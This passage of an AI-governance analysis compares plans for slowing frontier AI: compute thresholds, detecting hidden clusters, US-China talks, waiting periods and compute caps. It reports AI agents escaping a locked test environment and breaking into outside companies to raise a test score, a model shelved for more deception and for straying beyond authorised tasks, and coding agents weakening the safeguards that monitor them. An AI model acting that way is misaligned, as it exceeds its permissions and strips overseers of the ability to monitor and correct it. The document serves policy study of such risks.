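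Koopmanschap and Barten expect low-bandwidth training to make any given threshold harder to enforce, and think it might eventually make consumer graphics cards useful for training too. Low-bandwidth training would also make the MIRI agreement's limits on network speed less effective.

Tracking chips from the factory would still work, because a chip's record does not depend on how many others are in the same building. Relying on informants would also still work, and a project with many sites might need more staff who could expose it. But an agreement that relies on finding large data centres would no longer be enough. Governments would have to count all the chips an organisation controls.

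### Which plans fail first

MAIM is the most exposed to a fall in required compute because it may have to begin without inspections. A cluster of 10,000 H100s performs about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. Once a dangerous system needs less than that, a rival could train it within a year at a site near the limit of what satellites can recognise. If the requirement is 10²⁷ FLOP today, it would drop to that level in about 20 months if it falls threefold a year, or 10 months if it falls tenfold. If the requirement is already 10²⁵ FLOP, spies have to find the project by means other than satellites.

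Koopmanschap and Barten found that *Keep the Future Human* and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would both track new chips, but that neither contains a measure for finding hidden facilities. Their bans could therefore fail even while dangerous AI still requires far more compute than the legal limit, because nobody would be looking for the chips that already exist.

The bans at 10²⁷ FLOP can also fail even if nobody cheats. As algorithms improve, a dangerous training run would need less compute. Below 10²⁷ FLOP, the developer would need only a licence, and below 10²⁵ it would need no approval under the training rules. A capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ after 4.2 years at the threefold rate, or after two years at the tenfold rate. MacAskill's coalition has the same problem, because it would let outsiders train models of up to 10²⁷ FLOP without permission.

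The MIRI agreement would keep dangerous training illegal for longer, since it requires approval for training runs as small as 10²² FLOP. Its low thresholds protect against uncertainty about how much compute is dangerous, but they make enforcement much less certain. Enforcers would have to find clusters of more than 16 H100s, and satellites can identify only far larger ones. From the first day, enforcers would have to rely on sales records, inspections and informants to find clusters of between 16 and several thousand chips.

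Falling compute requirements for training would weaken Plan A later if Plan A is right that a covert project needs years of large experiments, and much sooner if it is wrong. Defensive acceleration has no threshold to enforce, so falling requirements would not defeat it outright. They would still give defenders less time to prepare and let more attackers train their own models instead of having to steal one.

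The most useful measurement would be a yearly estimate of the least compute needed to produce a particular dangerous ability. Researchers could take an existing ability, such as a leading model's hacking skill, and try to reproduce it with less and less training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests a similar approach for updating thresholds, using broad capability tests and a large safety margin. Researchers would need companies to disclose how much compute they used, including in post-training, where public data are poorest. Ho also wants experiments at larger scales, which would show whether small clusters benefit from new algorithms as much as large ones do.

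Governments could test detection too, by asking inspectors to find a set of clusters whose locations only the organisers know. If inspectors regularly found sites with a few hundred chips, the low thresholds would look much more practical. If they missed sites with several thousand, even a ban at 10²⁷ would soon become ineffective at the faster rates of progress.

Neither experiment can establish how much compute the first superintelligence would need, because nobody has built one. Measurements of existing abilities would show how quickly a safety margin shrinks, but governments would still have to judge how large the margin should be at the start.

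## Who can build dangerous AI, and what they intend

The size of the safety margin governments need depends partly on how many developers could use it up, and whether any of them would want to. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Two other American companies, Meta and xAI, also train very large models. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.*, name Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and Alibaba as Chinese companies that are catching up. About nine developers are therefore at or near the frontier, all in the United States or China.

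Far more actors could build a model as good as the leading ones of a few years ago. Heim's estimate of about 30 actors referred to the leading models of 2023, when GPT-4 took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the compute required has fallen threefold a year since then, training an equally capable model now takes about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, or nine days on 1,000 H100s. If it has fallen tenfold a year, training takes two weeks on 16 H100s. A plan aimed at an ability that already exists may therefore have to restrain thousands of people, rather than the nine companies that may be enough for now if the plan is aimed only at superintelligence.

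### How far behind China is

The gap between US and Chinese models looks small on test scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports figures from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence that put Chinese models 6% behind in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous 12 months. The gap was about 3% by October, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), though the Chinese state owns that newspaper.

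Estimates in months put China further behind. Finke assumes an American lead of about seven months. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lead could reach nine. He blames American export controls, the immaturity of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation from American models.

A 3% difference in scores can take months to close, so the estimates based on scores and the estimates in months may both be right. Scores also cover only the models that outsiders can test. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release in April, so a ranking of public models would have left it out. The estimates in months are more useful for judging how long a pause would last.

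The hardware gap is much wider. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has abundant electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

If developers in both countries had equally good algorithms, a fourteenfold shortage of compute would put China about 2.4 years behind at the threefold rate of progress, or 14 months at the tenfold rate. The actual lag is shorter. Chinese developers may use their chips more efficiently, smuggle or rent others, or learn from American models. The fourteenfold figure also compares two sites and does not measure each country's total compute. But if learning from American models explains much of the difference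 between the calculated and actual lag, Chinese progress would slow if American companies stopped.

### How much time a pause would gain

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months, and that estimate has held up well. Estimates from late 2026 are slightly longer. Catching up is also easier than going further, because a Chinese company that reached the paused American frontier would have nobody left to copy and less compute with which to advance. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how long it would take to get from the frontier to superintelligence.

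But AI models have become more capable since they wrote. The most advanced American models can already break into well-defended computers, so if the United States paused today, China could acquire a dangerous ability just by catching up.

Their other estimate, that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before the next developer arrived, has weaker support. It relies on a 2025 comparison of models by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. A third country could start by downloading open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese and only some months behind the American leaders. It would need a data centre, but Finke notes that the fastest frontier facility so far took around four months to build and that the fastest planned gigawatt-scale one should take 12. A shortage of chips could still hold a third country back for two years, so the estimate depends on how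 effective the export controls accompanying the pause would be.

Based on these building times, Finke recommends letting a country leave an agreement on four months' notice, so that it can stay ahead of an outsider that suddenly acquires enough chips. The MIRI agreement requires twelve months' notice. MIRI is at least as worried about the country that leaves as about the outsider.

Open weights also shorten the time between a rival state gaining an ability and everyone else gaining it. Because Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their best models, a criminal gang may get a new ability soon after the Chinese government does. That would change if the government told the companies to stop publishing them.

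### Whom each plan is trying to stop

Most plans worry about several kinds of culprit, but each depends on one more than the others.

| Main culprit | Plan that depends on it most | What the culprit does |
|---|---|---|
| Any developer, however careful | The MIRI agreement | Builds a misaligned system despite good intentions |
| A developer in a hurry | MAGIC, Plan A and Amodei's programme | Skips safety work that a slower developer would do |
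| A rival state | MAIM | Seeks dominance, or loses control of its AI while trying |
| A terrorist | The nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy*; measures to adapt society | Gets hold of a model and attacks |
| A government with too much control | Buterin's d/acc | Uses AI, or its power over AI, against its own people |

Scher and colleagues expect threats to their treaty from countries that never join and from members that run secret projects. They do not assume that either is malicious. They consider a secret project by a friendly democracy as bad as one by a dictatorship, which is why their plan has so few exceptions.

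They also concede that an authoritarian government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, and they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards. They think the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up in control of an aligned superintelligence. Buterin also fears that outcome, but he would trust the inspectors less than they do.

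### One ability and five culprits

The hacking skill of Anthropic's Mythos model is a real case in which the appropriate rule depends on who is assumed to pose the threat. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that on 7 April Anthropic disclosed that the model had taught itself to find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. Suppose a government wants to stop such a model from shutting down a power grid, and electricity companies need 12 months to repair their software. Suppose also that an American competitor matches the model in three months, and that China and the makers of open-weight models do so in seven.

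| Who attacks the grid | When they get the ability | Months of exposure | A rule that could be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, against its developer's wishes | At once | 12 | A ban on training it |
| A hasty competitor's model | Month 3 | 9 | A licence that requires proven containment |
| A rival state | Month 7 | 5 | A threat that the state believes, or a treaty that others can check |
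| A terrorist | Month 7, from open weights | 5 | Keeping such weights closed until month 12 |
| The country's own government | At once, if it can demand access | 12 | Legal limits on its access, with outside oversight |

Checking customers' identities would hinder a terrorist, but it would not help if the model escaped during testing, before it had any customers. The threat of retaliation might restrain a rival state, whose own power grid could be attacked in return, but it would not deter a terrorist who expects to die. Licensing does not work against a state, because the state can approve its own projects.

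Only the ban on training could stop all five, and only if it began before anyone trained the model and every state obeyed it. It is already too late for this ability. Rules can also work against each other. A law that lets officials inspect and seize dangerous models would help against a hasty competitor, but it would give the ability to the government in the last row.

In this example, repairing the software is the only measure that doesn't depend on who the attacker is. This is the best argument for d/acc, and it holds as long as somebody can make the repair.

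### What developers' own accidents suggest

The most direct evidence about careful developers comes from the companies themselves. The OpenAI agents behind the July attacks escaped from a locked test environment and broke into Modal Labs as well as Hugging Face. According to Axios, they were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause training. *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*, a September Reuters story published by KSL, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins that their agents carried out without being instructed to.

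Nobody at either company appears to have wanted the damage. The agents caused it before any release, during work partly meant to measure the danger. A rule that applies only when a company releases a model would have taken effect too late to prevent it.

In late September, OpenAI halted the rollout of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). The reported problems included more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. Altman said the next day that OpenAI was "pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model", as quoted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

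MIRI can reasonably argue that companies unable to contain the agents of 2026 will not contain a superintelligence. Supporters of pacing can answer that the companies found the problems, published them and changed course, which is how engineers normally learn. The incidents are consistent with both views, but they are strong evidence against the idea that danger comes only from bad people, and so against any plan that exempts responsible developers.

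Haste could also lead companies to build dangerous AI. More than 1,200 employees had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter by the time of the Axios article, and they wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down. This is somewhat overstated, since OpenAI paused training on its own after the July break-ins and Anthropic later delayed a large training run by six weeks, but both delays were short. Scher and colleagues report that Elon Musk has explained his part in the race by saying it would happen without him.

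Evidence about escapes could distinguish between the two explanations. If agents kept escaping from companies that had plenty of time and used the best containment available, the technology itself would be the problem, as MIRI believes. If escapes became rare once outside evaluators could delay a test or a training run, haste would look like the main cause. Someone other than the developer has to count the escapes, because so far the public mostly knows about the incidents that companies chose to disclose.

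### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of the largest American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred name for all artificial intelligence, so the accord covers ordinary systems as well as superintelligence in the usual sense. The signatories included Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia.

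Under the voluntary safety pact between Trump and AI CEOs, each company promises internal controls, an independent auditor to check them, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports, according to Rugaber and colleagues. The companies also promise to protect against AI gaining unintended access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump called the pact "morally binding" and planned a committee of about ten people to oversee it. According to the pact's text, some of these steps might later become law.

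Several companies were already doing some of what the accord calls for. It sets no limit on the size of a training run or the speed of progress, and no penalty for breaking a promise. It would be enough only if the danger came from mistakes that an auditor could spot and a company's own board would then pay to correct. That assumes a careful developer with a fairly easy alignment problem, and leaves out rival states and terrorists. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that even the companies that signed should be trusted so much to police themselves.

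### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. After the first meeting, scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) wrote that the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "remain promising".

At the September meeting, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to AI throughout.

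Trump then showed little interest in the dialogue. Two days after the summit ended, he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and compared warnings about AI to other "hoaxes". Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) also quotes him as saying he was keeping China at a distance because America was "leading by a lot". China's government sounded more willing and called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). However, a country that is behind in AI gives up very little by expressing support for talks.

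Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped the two countries would also exchange standards for testing models, according to a Chinese-language report on his speech (Phoenix New Media, 2026). Trump told NBC afterwards that the two leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said the same day that he would not allow strong regulation.

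Bessent added that the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in any major military action. This is the most specific promise so far, and it concerns a real danger, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how it will work. An outsider could hardly check whether it is being kept, because a person who approves every recommendation within a second would still count as involved. The promise also does not limit how capable either country's AI becomes.

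Three days before Trump and Xi met, the United States tightened its chip controls again and extended them to data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. The US government is willing to talk about accidents, but it still intends to keep its lead.

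### Whether China would accept a deal

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's progress, and to offer to hold off in exchange for a mutual deal. The November chip controls put pressure on China but came with no public offer to remove them if China agreed to limits.

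In July, Asia Times reported a consensus among Chinese commentators that more restrictions would only push Chinese companies to become self-sufficient. Some commentators also thought Washington had asked for talks because it feared it was losing. Bessent's account partly supports the point about self-sufficiency. He said China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was building its own, although he thought it was many years behind.

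If China falls further behind, as Ahmed expects, a deal that lets it catch up becomes more attractive to China and less attractive to the United States. If China catches up without a deal, American leaders lose their reason to refuse one, but China has less to gain. Plan A would offer China near-equality, which is about the best it could hope for, but evidence from September suggests that this American president would reject such a deal.

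Governments' fear of AI could matter more than the gap. Governments accepted nuclear inspections they would otherwise have found intolerable, and Finke attributes this to how strongly they believed in the danger. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at one in three or higher. Finke assumes that any governments ready to negotiate limits on AI would see its risks in a similar way, but a president who speaks of hoaxes does not see them that way.

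American voters are more worried. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73% feared that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI down. Even so, Garekar (2026) judged significant legislation or global cooperation unlikely until major incidents occurred, in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. The July break-ins evidently were not major enough to bring about either. A plan that waits for a worse incident has to assume that it will change leaders' minds and that the damage will still be recoverable.

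### What would show how states will behave

Neither government has yet had to give up anything it valued, so the summits are weak evidence that the two are willing to agree. Better evidence would be a painful concession, such as China letting American inspectors into the Horinger site, or the United States relaxing some chip controls in return for a verified limit on training. A smaller test would be for both to publish the same definition of an incident. Trump and Xi could do this at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they expect to meet again.

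Judging whether a state can be deterred takes different evidence from judging whether it would sign a treaty, because a state can reject every treaty and still back down when threatened. If a government postponed a large training run or opened it to inspection after a specific warning, or came to terms after sabotage, that would suggest it was deterrable. Rebuilding the project underground would suggest the opposite. China's response to chip controls is the nearest case so far, and it suggests that China would work around pressure rather than give in. But export controls are a much milder threat than an attack on a data centre, and Washington imposed them without naming any project that China could have stopped to avoid them.

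A state that hid a large data centre during negotiations, and carried on after other states discovered it and made threats, would be unwilling to cooperate and impossible to deter. The only plans that would still work against it are those that do not need its consent, such as repairing software, protecting one's own model weights, or stopping the state by force.

The incident channel may provide the first real test. Sooner or later, a company in one of the two countries will probably lose control of an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other. If the company's government reports this promptly, with enough technical detail to help the victims, it will have accepted some embarrassment for the sake of safety. Otherwise, the victims will have to work out where the attack came from and guess whether it was an accident.

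## How fast AI advances, and how much time safety needs

Whether two rival governments have time to build that sort of trust depends on three speeds, which most authors treat as one. The first is how fast AI capability grows today. The second is how fast it would grow if AI R&D were automated, which could be much faster. The third is how fast alignment and defences improve, and a plan works only if they are ready before dangerous systems are. The table shows what supporters of each position say about these speeds, or what must be true of them for the position to hold.

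| Position | Growth in capability | Effect of automated AI research | Pace of alignment and defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | Superintelligence could come soon | Far superhuman AI within months or a few years | Possibly decades |
| MAGIC | A model could become dangerous during one training run | Not stated | Unknown, so work stops until there is proof |
| MacAskill's coalition | Larger training runs bring AGI sooner | Possibly very fast, possibly modest | Fast once AI matches human researchers |
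| Plan A | Smarter-than-human AI in one to ten years | Fast, and faster with more chips | About five years of work by expert-level AI |
| Amodei's programme | Much faster since mid-2026 | Could outrun people's ability to control AI | One or two extra years would help greatly |
| MAIM | Gradual until AI does the research | A decade of progress in a year | The threat applies whether alignment is easy or hard |
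| Buterin's d/acc | Slow enough to prepare, or slowed by a soft pause | No developer pulls far ahead | Years, but sooner in an emergency |
| AI as normal technology | Effects spread over decades | Effects stay gradual | Institutions can keep up |

The final column determines how long a slowdown must last, but it has the least evidence. Companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but nobody has a comparable measure of progress in alignment.

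### How much AI research AI can do

In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). The company wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern still needed supervision. According to Fortune (2026), a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

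OpenAI published more detailed estimates in November, sorting tasks by how long a person would need for them. These are the shares that agents finished without human help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports an estimated success rate of 79% for watching training runs for problems and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents, so better delegation could explain part of the improvement since March.

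Researchers at OpenAI value AI agents highly but do not yet trust their judgement. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the median respondent to a survey of 101 people would give up 40% of their team's staff for three months' access to the best agents. Researchers also complained about "AI slop". They said people came up with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

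Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it completes most of it from a broad instruction, with a person supervising. Claude itself produced some of the ratings behind the estimate.

How much AI speeds up research depends on how much of the work is left to people. If AI finished 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, with every step done in sequence, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. On the same assumptions, AI would have to do 90% of the work to produce the tenfold speed-up that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine.

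METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, estimated in a November report that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks AI assistance explains most of the increase. But the estimate did not come from a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR considered most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a wider interval of about 1.3 to 3 for the overall pace and adds that METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

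Whether the acceleration continues depends partly on where progress comes from. If it comes mostly from many small improvements, agents that complete routine tasks can keep speeding it up. If it depends on occasional inventions, people may remain the bottleneck for longer.

Benchmarks can exaggerate what AI does in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on how long a task AI can complete with 80% success. Forecasts extrapolated from benchmark scores had AI completing tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's data supported and 41 times as long as Google's data supported. Naam also found that the gap for OpenAI widened between June and October. This is a good reason to distrust forecasts that AI will soon do years of work unaided. It is much weaker evidence against METR's estimate, because a company can double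 its speed by giving AI thousands of short tasks.

### Why forecasts differ by decades

A 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues gives a much later date than the companies do. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for automating AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

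The forecasts differ partly because they concern different milestones. A single task that AI can't do is enough to delay the survey's milestone, whereas AI companies could automate their own research even if the work of lawyers and teachers stayed the same. The survey also came three years before the acceleration that Amodei dates to the summer of 2026, so it is weak evidence about the current pace.

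The biggest disagreement is about whether the acceleration compounds. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its Anthropic study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). That threshold is roughly a doubling of the earlier pace, with AI as the plausible cause of the doubling. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

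A simple example shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose progress has been measured to be twice as fast as before, so a year's worth at the old pace now takes six months. That measurement doesn't determine whether progress will keep accelerating, or by how much. If each further year's worth takes half as long as the one before, any number of them will fit into the next 12 months. If each takes 90% as long, the next ten will take more than three years.

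*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes that better algorithms come from computing power used for experiments. That assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves itself explosively without more chips, and the paper acknowledges that others contest it. If the assumption is right, a limit on compute would slow AI progress a lot, but the limit would cause less delay if AI researchers can find better ideas with few experiments.

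### How much delay a waiting period would buy

Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to simulate Amodei's proposed 60 to 90-day wait before companies use a new model for AI R&D, along with Anthropic's smaller measures. His earlier milestone is AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI R&D, and his later one is AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

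| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic's six-week postponement of a large training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, according to a model that Lifland thinks slightly underestimates the delay. The effect is small because the company's other research continues in the meantime.

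All these figures are medians of very wide ranges, and some of the assumptions are generous. Lifland assumes that the 60- to 90-day rule begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version would cover only significantly more capable models, so companies could still use minor updates immediately. The 14-day estimate assumes that the wait continues throughout the period of rapid progress, but Anthropic has adopted the wait only as an experiment.

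In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The same wait causes a longer delay when progress is faster, because a 60-day-old model is then further behind. That would explain why the delay grows between Lifland's two milestones.

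Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and 126 days is about a third of one year. Lifland wants a longer wait. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, suggests six months. He also suggests a fixed cutoff that would bar companies from using any model made after January 2026 for AI R&D. A fixed cutoff gets stricter every month, because the best permitted model never improves.

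### The case for capping compute instead

The AI Futures Project would rather limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they say governments should use the year to negotiate Plan A or a halt.

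Companies would record every job on their chips, classify each one by whether it advances capability, and publish the totals after an independent auditor checked them. In Larsen and Dean's example, a company devotes 64% of its compute to capability research and 4% to research with little effect on capability. Under a cap, much of the compute freed from capability research would go to customers.

A rough calculation suggests where a one-year delay might come from. Going from 64% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of about 4.3. Under Larsen's earlier rule, a tenfold cut makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower, so this cut would make it about three times slower. An explosion that would have taken six months would take about 18, a delay of one year. The same cap would add about four years to a two-year explosion, but only about two months to a one-month explosion.

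The argument for capping research compute is that any real slowdown has to reduce the inputs to AI research or make companies use them less efficiently. Compute is the easiest input to audit. An auditor could also catch a company that obeyed a waiting period on most of its chips and secretly broke it on the rest. However, a cap set as a share of a company's compute weakens as the company buys more chips. If its total compute triples, a 15% cap allows three times as much compute for research. Westover avoids this by proposing a limit of zero, or of 10% of the compute a company had at the end of 2026.

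Another weakness is that research is hard to classify. Larsen and Dean would count any work that advances capability at all as capability research, even if it also improves safety, and they admit that this definition has many edge cases. A strict reading would restrict some alignment research, while a loose one would encourage companies to relabel their experiments.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether extra compute for safety has to come from capability research. Gan uses an economic model of a company that divides its chips between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the risk by less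 than one additional percentage point at the same budget.

That result is almost the reverse of Larsen and Dean's example, in which customers gain chips. It follows from the model's assumption that more compute for safety research reliably produces knowledge that lowers the risk, even if superintelligence arrives on the same date. If alignment depends more on years of thinking and on learning from mistakes that take time to appear, extra chips would help much less than delay.

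Amodei also proposes that governments block models whose developers have not made enough progress on safety and security. Westover compares relying on such a rule to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. He argues that a company might make dangerous discoveries, and thieves might steal them, before it tried to deploy anything. He adds that nobody yet knows how to argue convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors under commercial pressure would probably approve it. He concedes that such a rule could also pause development for too long.

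*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, March 2026) distinguishes progress in safety from the ability to evaluate risk and the ability to restrain development. Compute caps initially require little ability to evaluate risk, since they apply whether or not a particular model looks dangerous. But somebody has to evaluate the risk before deciding when to lift them.

### What would end a slowdown

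How a plan would end shows how quickly its authors expect safety to improve. Finke surveyed how earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment ended. None of them includes conditions for ending the whole treaty once its goal has been met. They mostly set time limits and rules for withdrawal. For example, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991 had a term of 15 years, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25.

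Finke then grades possible conditions for relaxing limits on AI by accuracy (how well a condition reflects the true risk) and verifiability (how easily everyone can agree that it has been met). The last column adds the belief about safety that each condition seems to require.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Belief it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Safety will improve enough by then |
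| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Today's systems reveal the dangers of later ones |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | A careful team will know when to proceed |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Experts will recognise success |

MIRI's proposed conditions for ending a halt include strong controls on misuse and an expert consensus that alignment methods work on superintelligence. These conditions fit a belief that making AI safe may take decades, but that people will eventually be able to tell when it is safe. Amodei's waiting period would end after a fixed time, regardless of what had been learned. A fixed period makes sense if developers mainly need time to examine each model, but much less sense if they lack methods that could make it safe.

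Practical tests can make an AI system seem safer than it is. Finke describes a test in which people spent a combined 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early. Incident counts can mislead in a similar way, because a good record with restricted systems is weak evidence about unrestricted ones.

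An expert council could make a broader judgement, such as whether lifting the limits would substantially raise the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years. Governments might resist this because they could weigh the risks differently from the council and would give up some control. They could instead ask the council whether researchers had solved particular technical problems, such as proving that an AI system meets a safety requirement. Finke lists several candidate problems but recommends none.

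Finke recommends letting the agreement run for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions. If governments could not then agree on them, they could extend the limits by two years or end the agreement. A deadlock could therefore end the limits before anybody knew how to build advanced AI safely. The MIRI agreement has no expiry date, so a deadlock there would prolong the halt. Finke also warns that companies expecting a time limit to lapse could spend the final years preparing to race. His schedule suits governments that think five years might be enough, or that would refuse to sign anything longer.

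### Whether AI can speed up alignment research

A short pause becomes more attractive if AI can do much of the safety work. OpenAI cites this possibility as one reason for automating research, since an automated AI researcher could also do alignment research. Lifland doubts that reliable methods for aligning superintelligence are only a year or two away, even allowing for what he calls the companies' "nebulous plans" to use AI for safety research.

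Whether reliable alignment arrives before dangerous systems depends on how much AI speeds up alignment research compared with capability research. Suppose that, at the pace of research before AI sped it up, dangerous systems were four years away and reliable alignment was ten years away.

| Speed-up of capability research | Speed-up of alignment research | Dangerous systems arrive | Alignment is ready | Extra time needed |
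|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4 years | 10 years | 6 years |
| 2× | 2× | 2 years | 5 years | 3 years |
| 4× | 2× | 1 year | 5 years | 4 years |
| 2× | 4× | 2 years | 2.5 years | 6 months |

If AI speeds up capability and alignment research equally, the necessary pause gets shorter but never disappears. In this example, two extra years would be enough if AI made both kinds of research at least three times as fast. If AI sped up capability research by less than that, two years would be enough only if it sped up alignment research more.

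AI may speed up capability research more than alignment research. METR measured the acceleration on clearly defined tasks, which are common in capability research because researchers can check whether a new method raises a model's score. Alignment researchers often have to judge whether a model that behaves well today would still do so with more power, and they have no score that can settle this. The Rundown AI likewise cautions that gains on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with less clear goals.

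Even work with clear answers takes a lot of checking. OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model in October, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Mathematicians can use software to check a proof, but alignment has no equivalent. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI also disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Agents that interfere with their own monitoring would need close supervision to do alignment research.

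Much safety work is ordinary engineering, such as running experiments, building monitors and testing defences. Agents already have a 79% success rate on one such task, watching training runs for problems. Companies can also move staff to safety work. OpenAI's count of contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase among the research areas it tracked. New hires and the aftermath of the July break-ins account for part of the rise. The count measures effort, so the knowledge gained may have grown by much less.

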